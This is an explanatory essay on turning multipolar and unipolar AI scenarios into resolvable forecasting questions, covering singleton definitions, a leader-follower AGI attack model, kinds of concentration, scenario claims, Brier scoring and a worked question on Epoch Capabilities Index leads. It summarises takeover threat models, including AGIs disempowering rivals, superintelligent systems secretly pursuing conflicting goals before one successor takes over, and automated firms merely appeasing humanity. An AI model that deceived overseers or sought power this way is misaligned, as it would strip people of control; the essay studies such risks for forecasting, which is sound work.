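# Turning multipolar AI scenarios into forecasting questions that can be resolved

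## What multipolar and unipolar mean, and what makes a question resolvable

Multipolar and unipolar describe how power might be spread once AI systems become very capable. In a multipolar world, several developers, companies, states or AI systems hold comparable power and have to take one another into account. In a unipolar world, one of them is so far ahead that the others cannot stop it. Writers on the future of AI mostly describe these worlds through scenarios, which are narratives set some years ahead about who builds what and who ends up in charge. Scenarios are hard to check because readers who disagree about whether one is plausible can all follow the news for five years and keep their opinions.

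Forecasting questions offer a way to check a scenario. Each is about a definite future event. Forecasters estimate the event's probability, and when the date arrives, a public source settles the answer. To turn a scenario into such questions, an author has to know what "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean and how to write a question that two strangers will later answer the same way.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

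The extreme form of a unipolar world is called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

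Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) that nobody could thwart. It also covers a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself, provided it coordinates behaviour across world society. A singleton can contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, for instance by preventing arms races.

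The number of agencies at the top is therefore separate from the number of people with a say. In a paper on openness in AI development, Bostrom (2017) noted that a singleton is compatible with a future that many people shape together and with one that a small group has captured. A forecast that "power will concentrate" could be about either number.

In the same paper, Bostrom described the multipolar case as a world with "many independent centres of initiative". *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it more plainly as a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. This definition is too broad, because the present world satisfies it, as did the world of 1900. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) is more specific. Its multipolar case is a fairly stable equilibrium in which several AIs compete and cooperate well into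 the period of explosive progress.

Forecasters need terms for trajectories of AI development as well as end states, because they cannot wait for the end state to resolve a question. On a multipolar trajectory, several independent actors keep comparable power during and after the arrival of very capable AI. On a unipolar trajectory, one actor (a lab, a state, a merged project or an AI system) gains a lead that the others cannot close, and the end state is a singleton.

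A leading project could establish a singleton if it gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, an earlier set of notes for the same reading group, Grace (2014) summarises this as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Whether any AI project could get one is disputed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting passage to those notes, argued that new technologies usually diffuse, because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by hoarding it. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter thought this bar too high, since a project might only need to overpower the world's armies and could steal part of what it lacked. By Christiano's reasoning, a team with a hundred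 billion dollars would need a 100-fold rise.

### Counting superintelligences

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences to expect. They call a scenario unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do so through cooperation or conflict. The polarity problem is to calculate the probability of a unipolar scenario, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

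Their count and Bostrom's definition can give different results. If ten superintelligences bound themselves to one enforceable world agreement, the scenario would be multipolar by the count but a singleton by the definition. Grace's notes describe another case that is hard to settle by counting. The instances of one AI might together be far more capable than humanity, yet give nobody a decisive advantage because different parties control them and they do not act as a unit.

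To estimate the probability, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model with two AGIs, a leader and a follower. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers its target unless the target has completed a defence. Four durations matter:

- takeoff time (TT), which runs from an AGI's coming into existence until it acts autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence
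- lag time (LT), the delay between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- attack time (AT), which the leader needs after takeoff to plan and execute an attack
- defence time (DT), which the follower needs after takeoff to plan and execute a defence

The leader can strike at TT + AT. The follower is safe at LT + TT + DT. The outcome is unipolar when the strike comes earlier, and since TT appears on both sides it cancels:

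AT < LT + DT

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10, and the follower is 15 days behind. The follower survives because its lag and defence time add up to 25 days, less than the attack takes. With a lag of 25 days, the sum is 35 and the leader wins. Takeoff time doesn't affect the outcome in this simple model because it assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both AGIs. This result is surprising because Bostrom argues in his book, according to Grace's summary, that a faster takeoff widens the gap between projects.

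Nobody knows these durations, so the two philosophers work with probabilities. If either the defence time or the lag is longer than the attack time, the inequality holds and the outcome is unipolar. In one of their examples, a person expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack. That person might give a 92% probability that the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. This is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome, because the lag and the defence time may add up to more than the attack time even when neither exceeds it alone.

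The model makes clear what the disagreement is about, but reading its outputs as forecasts would be a mistake. It assumes a single round of action, attacks that always succeed against anyone undefended, and no possibility of a bargain. Of its quantities, only the lag has even a rough counterpart in present data, which is the time one developer takes to match another's model. A lag between product releases may differ considerably from a lag between takeoffs.

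The answer matters because the two outcomes carry different dangers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that one AGI in ten shares humanity's values. In a unipolar scenario, humanity then has a one-in-ten chance that the single superintelligence is on its side, while in a multipolar scenario about a tenth of the many superintelligences would be. They tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome for this reason, but caution that lasting conflict between the systems could harm humans. Bostrom's 2017 paper argues that if a technology such as an engineered microorganism makes destruction easy and protection hard, the chance that nobody uses it destructively falls as more independent actors gain access.

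### Three kinds of concentration

"Concentrated" is as ambiguous as "unipolar". The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a spectrum from a concentrated takeoff, within one organisation in one country, to a distributed one, across many organisations and countries. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, replied that the word covers three things that can vary independently.

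Concentration of development is the extent to which a few actors produce the leading models. Barnett suggests measuring it by the top developers' shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Concentration of services is the extent to which a few companies run the models and sell access to them. Concentration of control is the extent to which a few people or governments decide what the AIs do. At one extreme a single government or person commands every major system, and at the other billions of users each direct their own.

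Suppose three labs train every leading model and license them to four hundred hosting companies, which serve a billion people who each set the AI's tasks. A measure of market concentration such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums squared market shares, would be very high for development and low for services, while control would be widely dispersed. Observers could correctly call this world highly concentrated or decentralised, depending on which part they meant. In 2024 Barnett judged, without giving data, that development was concentrating, that there was moderately strong evidence services were consolidating, and that control remained more diffuse.

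When Barnett posted *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* on LessWrong, a discussion site, a commenter objected that one kind of concentration leads to the next. Whoever owns the models or the servers can cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and the commenter expected the owners to do so, which would leave control as concentrated as ownership. Barnett replied that Amazon could in principle override its cloud customers, but gives them wide discretion because it depends on their payments. He added that contracts and law might protect AI users as they protect bank account holders. He also conceded that observers might think control was dispersed and later find that a company, or a government able to nationalise the industry, had held it all along.

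Control is the kind of concentration most relevant to whether there is a singleton, but it has the least public data. Developer counts and market shares are evidence of control only when combined with an assumption about what the owners could get away with. Some events would be more direct evidence, such as a provider withdrawing its models from a whole class of customers or a state taking command of a lab.

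### The parts of a resolvable question

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it is more likely true than not. The claim is clear but has no deadline, so however many years pass without a singleton, a forecaster who bet on one can say it is still to come. A question is resolvable if its wording, date and source let two strangers agree on the answer afterwards.

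An everyday case shows what this requires. A commuter says: "The number 4 bus is getting unreliable." A resolvable version might read as follows.

> Will fewer than 75% of the number 4 bus's departures in March 2027 be on time, according to the bus company's monthly punctuality report? Forecasts close on 28 February 2027. If the company has not published the March figure by 31 May 2027, the question will be resolved using the city transport office's figure for that month. If that is missing too, the question is void. If the route gets a new number, the question still applies to the same route.

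| Part | What it fixes | In the bus question |
|---|---|---|
| Event or quantity | What to observe | Share of departures on time |
| Threshold | Which values mean yes | Below 75% |
| Dates | When forecasting stops and which period counts | 28 February 2027; March 2027 |
| Resolution source | Who settles it | The company's monthly report |
| Rule for unforeseen cases | What happens if the world does not cooperate | Second source, then void; follow the route |

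Each part of the question can go wrong. If the bus has run 95% on time for years, a threshold of 75% makes the answer nearly certain and the forecast uninformative. If forecasts stayed open through March, late entrants could watch the buses instead of predicting. The question above also doesn't fix the definition of "on time". If the company changed it in January from within five minutes to within ten, the answer would turn to no even though the buses ran exactly as before. A careful author would specify the definition in use on the day the question opened.

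A precise question can leave out part of what the original claim meant. The commuter may have been thinking of buses that leave early, or of overcrowding, which the punctuality figure would not measure at all. Question writers usually deal with this by asking several questions about one claim.

### Scoring

The most common way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives yes a 90% probability scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the answer is yes and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is no. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice as large, which matters when comparing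 scores from different tournaments.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as always reporting 50%.

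Forecasts are scored against outcomes, so a question that never resolves yields no score. Void questions can also distort a forecasting record. Suppose a question about the leading lab's market share relies on revenue figures that the labs publish. If one lab pulls far ahead and stops publishing, or a government secretly merges the labs, the question becomes void in the scenario it was meant to detect. The questions that do resolve then come disproportionately from worlds where nothing like this happened.

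### Indicators and signposts

An indicator is a quantity that somebody measures repeatedly by a stated method, such as the monthly punctuality of a bus route. A signpost is an indicator reading that is clearly more probable on one trajectory than on the other. Many good indicators never produce a signpost.

Suppose the commuter wants to know whether her bus is late because the company is short of drivers or because of roadworks on the bridge. Punctuality below 75% would be about as likely in either case, so it wouldn't help her decide. A jump in cancelled departures would help, because a driver shortage leads to cancellations, while roadworks mostly cause delays. Forecasters measure how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other.

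The number of labs that train models near the best available capability is an indicator in the same sense, but in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model a high count might not be evidence for a multipolar trajectory. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even when its rival starts on the same day. Until then, the field could look as crowded as it would on the way to a lasting balance.

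## The measurable claims in written multipolar scenarios

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model depended on how far a follower trails a leader. Anyone writing a scenario set in 2028 has to choose that gap too, along with many other quantities, such as the number of labs and the rate of economic growth. These choices are evidence of what the writer expects. A claim is measurable if it includes a quantity, rate or date that an outsider could compare with a public record.

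The numbers in a scenario are weaker evidence of how likely its writers think an outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each for *The future of AI* (2025). It considered giving them likelihoods but decided against it. It also left out any future in which powerful open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse, because it found misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such a future unlikely. The amount of misuse in the scenarios therefore doesn't show that CFG expects it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, likewise described the two scenarios for 2035 in its *AI Pathways* (2025) as "not predictions or endorsements".

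### Economies without a leading lab

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story about a "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing companies buy software that automates management, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they no longer need anyone else. Many companies remain, but competition has removed the people from them.

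Critch loosely dates one step, in which most companies in the web replace all their human workers "within a few years". He also says the web can operate with no input from outside companies, which implies that the share of its purchases from outsiders falls to zero. To calculate that share, a statistician would have to decide which companies belong to the web and know who supplies each of them.

Critch wrote the story in four versions to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which step. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, so either answer to a question about which group goes first would be consistent with his theory. Automation rises across companies in all four versions, so a question about that would be a better test.

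The versions follow the same trajectory but also differ in the records they would leave behind. In the first, the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. A question about trade between automated companies would then lose its resolution source just as the trade took off. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand more frequent and detailed reports on spending, which could give forecasters more data.

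The fastest version has the most precise numbers. On Day 1, a company releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These are software agents that arrange deals and take a cut. There are five DAOs by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60, and by Day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, three DAOs cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the other two, so growth rates alone would have pointed to a single winner, but the three agree to divide the planet into sectors to avoid a conflict.

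*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes similar competitive pressure on the whole of society. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to companies that hand decisions to AI, and states and cultures face similar pressures. The scenario doesn't require any AI system to seize power. The argument doesn't depend on how many developers or AI systems there are, so the paper doesn't forecast either number.

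*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from precise economic figures. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. In one version of the transition, the labour share "gradually tends toward zero". Kulveit and colleagues don't say how fast, so a labour share of 58% in 2035 would fit the claim as well as one of 20%. They also present a simplified model in which wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete, so several years of rising wages would not be evidence against their scenario.

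Some of the proposed measures are new, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. None of these has a forecast attached. A forecaster using them would have to choose the thresholds, so the resulting questions would partly test the forecaster's expectations instead of the scenario writers'.

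Economy-wide scenarios have few dates partly because their main process has no decisive moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a "multi-agent" risk, in which no single agent causes a single defining event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption. Forecasters could check that assumption years before they could check the conclusion, although a pause in progress might only delay the loss of control.

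Plurality is the aim of Foresight Institute's d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) scenario. In the scenario, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, coordination technologies and local infrastructure make people less dependent on central providers. When Foresight announced its scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter quoted passages about neighbourhood power grids that can disconnect from the main grid during a failure, local energy reserves, and seed cooperatives that supplement large-scale farming. These passages contain no quantities. The commenter objected that batteries are far too expensive for several days of storage, so a measurable version of the claim could specify the price at which such a reserve becomes affordable. Foresight also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in both scenarios.

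### Labs and blocs with dates

CFG's scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones build advanced AI. The characters are labs and governments, and most of their actions are dated.

In CFG's Big AI scenario, five American firms dominate. The cost of training and the incumbents' control of chips, cloud services and distribution keep newcomers out. Researchers who change jobs spread algorithmic secrets among the incumbents. By early 2026, three of the firms are "neck-and-neck" and two are close behind, and by early 2027 Chinese firms are more than a year behind. In one ending, US growth is one percentage point higher by 2028. This world is multipolar among companies but close to unipolar among states.

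Other scenarios stay multipolar because of open or stolen models. In one ending of the Plateau scenario, the lab FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, and rivals hire away its researchers and learn its methods. Four months later, a lab that usually releases its weights has a comparable model. In the Arms Race scenario, European systems are about nine months behind the leaders by mid-2026. China draws level with the United States by June 2027 after stealing model weights, but has fallen somewhat behind again by mid-2028. Whether a forecast of the gap between the two countries was right would therefore depend on the month it was for. In one ending of Arms Race, there are three blocs in 2029 because a nuclear standoff forces a truce and the European Union, which monitors the truce, wins the right to its own advanced AI.

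In one ending of CFG's Take-off scenario, the number of labs with superintelligent models rises in the years before a single system takes over the world. FrontierAI launches a superintelligent system in November 2028, a Chinese lab follows two months later, and smaller American and Chinese companies have their own by the end of 2029. In 2032, many of these systems turn out to be secretly pursuing conflicting goals. They negotiate and build a single successor that represents a weighted compromise between their goals, and it takes over.

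The economic figures are less closely related to polarity. World growth reaches 7% a year in an ending where an international treaty licenses a few companies, and passes 10% around 2031 in the Take-off scenario, which has more actors. Such rates mostly reflect how capable AI is and how widely people use it, rather than how many actors control it.

CFG also published the thresholds it used to build its scenarios, and these are closer to forecasting questions than the stories are. A "clear front-runner" is a developer at least one year ahead of its competitors. The United States has a narrow lead if its best developer is less than one year ahead of China's best. A powerful open-weight model is one trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run) whose developer made the weights public.

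The thresholds would still need work before two strangers could agree on the answers. CFG doesn't specify how to measure a developer's lead. It defines a narrow US lead as the best American developer being less than one year ahead of the best Chinese one, which, read literally, includes a world in which China is two years ahead. CFG assumed that there could not be both a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead without an international agreement. On the literal wording, this is true if the front-runner is American but not if it is Chinese.

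### Why a central lab makes dates easier

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a useful unipolar comparison because one fictional American company stays ahead of its rivals. The project supports the story with estimates of global chip production and of the computing power available to the best-resourced US company. According to CFG, it projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold each year.

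The leader's share of the world's AI computing power also depends on how fast everyone else expands, so that growth rate doesn't establish a growing lead. A leader that starts with 10% of the total and expands 3.4-fold in a year stays at 10% if the total also grows 3.4-fold, and rises to 13.6% if the total grows 2.5-fold. CFG's Take-off scenario starts with the largest training run growing 3.5-fold a year, slightly above the AI 2027 figure, yet several developers reach superintelligence in that scenario.

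Scenarios with a central lab produce dated claims more readily because organisations do things on particular days. If a lab releases a model and a rival later matches it, the lead is the time between the two dates. In a scenario about a whole economy, thousands of companies adopt AI at different speeds. The author can date the claim that "the economy has become mostly automated" only by choosing a cut-off for "mostly", and the argument seldom requires a particular one.

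Critch's stories support this explanation but suggest that the number of powers isn't the deciding factor. None of his versions has a dominant lab, yet one has a loose timescale of a few years while another, which begins with a product launch, counts the days. Those day counts need a calendar date to become forecasts, and Critch never suggests when Day 1 might be.

As a result, questions based on the texts' most precise claims would mostly be about competition between labs. In Barnett's terms, they would measure concentration of development and leave out control, which is most of what worries the economy-wide authors.

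The table lists the main claims. A public series is a dataset that someone publishes repeatedly and that covers the quantity in question.

| Text | Claim | Quantity implied | Does a public series exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, first version | Most companies in the web replace all human workers within a few years | Share of highly automated companies with no staff | No, only headcounts for some companies |
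| Critch, first version | The web needs no input from companies outside it | Share of its purchases from outsiders, falling to zero | No |
| Critch, fastest version | Dozens of DAOs by Day 60; deals with almost every major company by Day 150 | Number of DAOs; share of major companies dealing with them | Partly, since public blockchains record some DAOs but not most company deals |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Labour's share of GDP falls from about 60% towards zero | Labour share, with no rate | Yes |
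| Kulveit and colleagues | AI takes over a growing part of the economy | AI's share of GDP, with no value | Not as the separate category they propose |
| Foresight Institute, d/acc | Communities keep local energy reserves | Days of backup power, with no value | Partly, for installed storage |
| CFG, Big AI | Three US firms level and two close behind by early 2026 | Number of developers near the best capability | Partly, through benchmark scores of released models |
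| CFG, Big AI | Chinese firms more than a year behind by early 2027 | Lag in months | Partly, for released models |
| CFG, Big AI | US growth one point higher by 2028 | GDP growth due to AI | Yes for growth, no for the part due to AI |
| CFG, Plateau | An open-weight lab matches the leader after four months | Lag in months | Partly, for released models |
| CFG, Arms Race | China level with the United States by June 2027 | Lag in months | Partly, but both states hide their best models |
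| CFG, Take-off | A model released in late 2027 is five months out of date | Gap between internal and public models | No |
| CFG, Take-off | Flagship models use over 10²⁹ FLOP by summer 2028 | Training compute | Partly, through outside estimates |
| CFG, Take-off | World growth above 10% around 2031 | World GDP growth | Yes |
| AI 2027, as CFG cites it | The leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year | Compute growth at one company | Partly, through outside estimates |

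### Claims without measurable content

The table omits some of the most important claims in these texts. In Critch's story, the boards of the automated companies cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Either way, the companies sell people cheap goods, so sales, prices and living standards would look the same. The difference only becomes visible when the companies no longer need to appease anyone, which is too late for a forecast to be useful.

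The central idea in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the degree to which an economy, a culture or a state serves human preferences, has a related problem. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point against which to measure it. Their proposed indicators measure how much people take part in a system, which they identify as one cause of the system serving human preferences, but not whether it still does so. For example, labour's share of income could fall while public ownership of AI companies kept households rich and influential.

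Other claims involve a quantity that outsiders can't observe. The five-month gap in CFG's Take-off scenario exists because the lab keeps its best model to itself, and most people in the story don't know about it. A question about the gap could be resolved only if the lab later disclosed when it had finished the newer model, or if an auditor with access published the date.

CFG's threshold for automated AI research, that AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold, raises a similar difficulty. CFG adds that developers might not use this capability, in which case it would not affect the pace of releases. Even if they did, someone would have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. As a substitute, CFG used scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting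 solution and a score of 1 to a strong reference solution. The best score in CFG's 2024 baseline was 0.75, and CFG expects the benchmark to saturate before about 1.7. Beyond that point, the scores would be of little use for measuring further speed-ups. CFG expects this to happen in its Take-off scenario.

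## Rewriting a scenario claim as a question, step by step

Even a claim with a public series behind it needs work before anyone can forecast it. "Competition between labs stays close" becomes a question only after an author has decided which labs count, which ranking to use and how long one lab has to stay in front to prove the claim wrong. The work divides into eight steps:

1. Isolate one claim, leaving out its causes and consequences.
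2. Name a variable, meaning a quantity that would come out differently if the claim were false.
3. Choose the unit to count and the population to count it in.
4. Choose a resolution source that has published the variable regularly.
5. Use past values to set a threshold that leaves the answer uncertain.
6. Fix the dates on which forecasting closes, the period starts and ends, and the question resolves.
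7. Write rules for ties, revisions, mergers and a series that stops.
8. Apply the wording to past years and compare the answers with what the claim meant.

The test in step 8 can expose a poor choice in an earlier step, so an author may have to go through the steps more than once.

### The claim and its variable

A multipolar scenario might contain this sentence: "Because rivals copy every advance, no developer holds the lead for long, and nobody can risk slowing down." It combines a cause, a claim about the lead and a consequence. The claim about the lead is the easiest of the three to check, so it makes a good first question.

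*List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a January 2015 workshop and was published by the research group AI Impacts, includes a proposal to study ordinary software development, including how far ahead the leading team tends to be and how often the lead changes. AI Impacts marked the project as concrete, its label for ideas more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods. AI Impacts also suggested running prediction markets on near-term questions that bear on long-run expectations.

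The claim could be represented by the number of times the lead changes in a year, as in the workshop's list, or by the length of the longest lead. These variables can support opposite conclusions. If a developer loses first place for two days every month, the lead changes 24 times in a year, yet that developer is in front more than 90% of the time. Real data makes it easier to choose between the two variables.

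### Counting models or counting developers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In July 2026 it published an analysis of how long each model had held the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch counted 17 leading models from that date through June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

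The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* restated this as a lead that had "changed hands 17 times". OpenAI's models often overtook its own earlier ones, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean 17 changes between companies. A recount from Epoch's own scores also gives several other totals.

| What counts as a change of lead after GPT-4, to June 2026 | Epoch's July 2026 scores | If Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June |
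|---|---|---|
| A date on which a model sets a new record | 16 | 17 |
| A change of leading developer, judged by the best model at the end of each day | 8 | 9 |
| A change of leading developer, counting both records of 5 February 2026 | 10 | 11 |

The last column is there because Epoch's scores changed after they were published. In mid-June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 was first on the index with 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was second with 160. Epoch then re-estimated the scores of existing models, which reversed the order. In its July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 and Fable 5 has 161.00, so by those scores Fable 5 never led.

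The last row concerns 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (155.55) and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex (155.85). Both beat the previous record, which OpenAI held. If Anthropic's model counts as having led for part of that day, the lead passed to Anthropic and back to OpenAI, which adds two changes.

The length of each developer's lead can also be worked out from Epoch's release dates and scores:

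| Leading developer | Record-setting models | Start of lead | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
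| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 if Fable 5 took the lead; otherwise 202 by the end of June |

From the day GPT-4 lost the lead until Fable 5's release, OpenAI led on 662 of 831 days, or about 80%. Individual models held the lead for a median of seven weeks, but that is a poor guide to how long a company stays in front. The number of lead changes is also a poor guide to how close the race is. The leading developer changed four times in 2025, but OpenAI led for 320 days that year and Google's two leads totaled 45.

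The question should therefore be about how long a developer, rather than a model, holds the lead. If one company keeps replacing its own best model, that company still leads, and the scenario's claim that nobody holds the lead for long isn't met.

The population also needs a definition. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy in 2023, defines a "leading lab" as one that has, in the last two years, performed a training run within two orders of magnitude of the largest ever. Several labs can meet that definition at once, so it suits a count of competitors better than a question about who is first. Here, the population is every model with an ECI score. That leaves out models that outsiders cannot test, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent evaluators could not assess it because Anthropic had not released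 it publicly. The question therefore misses any progress that a lab keeps to itself, as in CFG's Take-off scenario.

### The source

A resolution source should have a record of regular publication, and the question should need only what the source already publishes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 machine-written questions after their dates had passed. The expert judged that three should be void because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the named source did not publish the required figure for each of the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

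The ECI does well on this test. Epoch's table lists each model's score, developer, release date and 95% confidence interval, and anyone may reuse it. The index covered 168 models by July 2026. Its weakness is that Epoch revises the scores, which are estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses Item Response Theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty from the same pool of results, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

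The pool of benchmarks keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions 41, the July analysis mentions more than 50, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the index that month.

A question about rank is safer than one about a score. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, ECI values are only meaningful when comparing models. The scale depends on two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch chose different ones, the answer to whether any model would pass 180 could change even if the models didn't, but the same model would still rank first. A question about rank is still risky when two models have nearly equal scores, as Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro did.

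### The threshold and the dates

The threshold should produce both yes and no answers on past data. The longest lead by one developer within 2024 was 111 days (OpenAI, from 12 September to the end of the year), and within 2025 it was 216 days. A 90-day threshold would have produced a yes in both years and a 300-day threshold a no in both, so forecasts on either would probably cluster near certainty. A 180-day threshold would have produced a no in 2024 and a yes in 2025. Two years is a small sample, but there is little earlier data because the index's public scores start in 2023.

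A question writer can use several ranges instead of one threshold. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has eight, from below 155 to 185 or more. For the lead question, the ranges could be under 90 days, 90 to 179, 180 to 269, and 270 or more, though a yes-or-no version is easier to explain and score.

The period is calendar year 2027, and forecasting closes the day before it starts. Only days inside the period count. Most of GPT-4's 352-day lead fell in 2023, so it would have contributed only 59 days to a question about 2024. Counting earlier days would give a head start to the company in front on opening day, and the lead can change quickly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 174, according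 to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data.

The resolver should wait a few weeks after the period ends so Epoch has time to score models from late December. Fable 5 was on the index about a week after its release.

### Rules for awkward cases

Epoch's table has two dates for each model, and the answer can depend on which one the question uses. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Going by release dates, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead between those two days. Going by announcement dates, o3 was already ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so OpenAI led continuously for 432 days, from September 2024 to November 2025. The question uses the release date because an announcement commits a company to very little.

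The question also needs a rule for revised scores. Manifold's market resolves on the latest official scores at the end of the year, whatever changes Epoch has made to the method or the benchmarks. The resolver may adjust the scores if their meaning changes. This protects the market against a new scale, but forecasters have to guess how the resolver would use that discretion. The lead question resolves from a single edition of the table, because revisions can change the length of a lead. In the June 2026 edition, OpenAI's lead within 2026 ended on 9 June after 159 days, which is too short for a yes. In the July edition, it had reached 181 days by the end of June.

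The confidence intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro (158.4 to 170.3) and Fable 5 (158.2 to 169.2) overlap too much to establish which model is better. An author could count a change of lead only if the new model's interval lies wholly above the old one's. But this rule would erase Google's lead in late 2025, because GPT-5's interval reaches 156.3 and no model had an interval wholly above that between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.5's in April 2026. Epoch ranks by point estimates and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The question follows Epoch's ranking, so a near-tie might decide the answer, but every forecaster can see that risk in advance.

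Exact ties also happen, as in July, when o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both had 147.10. The simplest rule is that the developer already in front keeps the lead until another scores strictly higher.

If two developers merge, they should count as one from the day the merger is complete. This could lengthen a lead, which is appropriate because a merger of the two best labs is one way a multipolar trajectory could end.

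The question also needs a rule for models that become unavailable. For example, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a US government directive in June 2026. A withdrawal does not end the leading developer's lead, because the developer still has the model.

Finally, Epoch might stop publishing the index. *AI safety forecasting questions* proposes a "resolution council", a panel that would use its own judgement to answer questions that have no source. This keeps a question from being voided, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event, so a second index is a better first fallback.

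### The finished question

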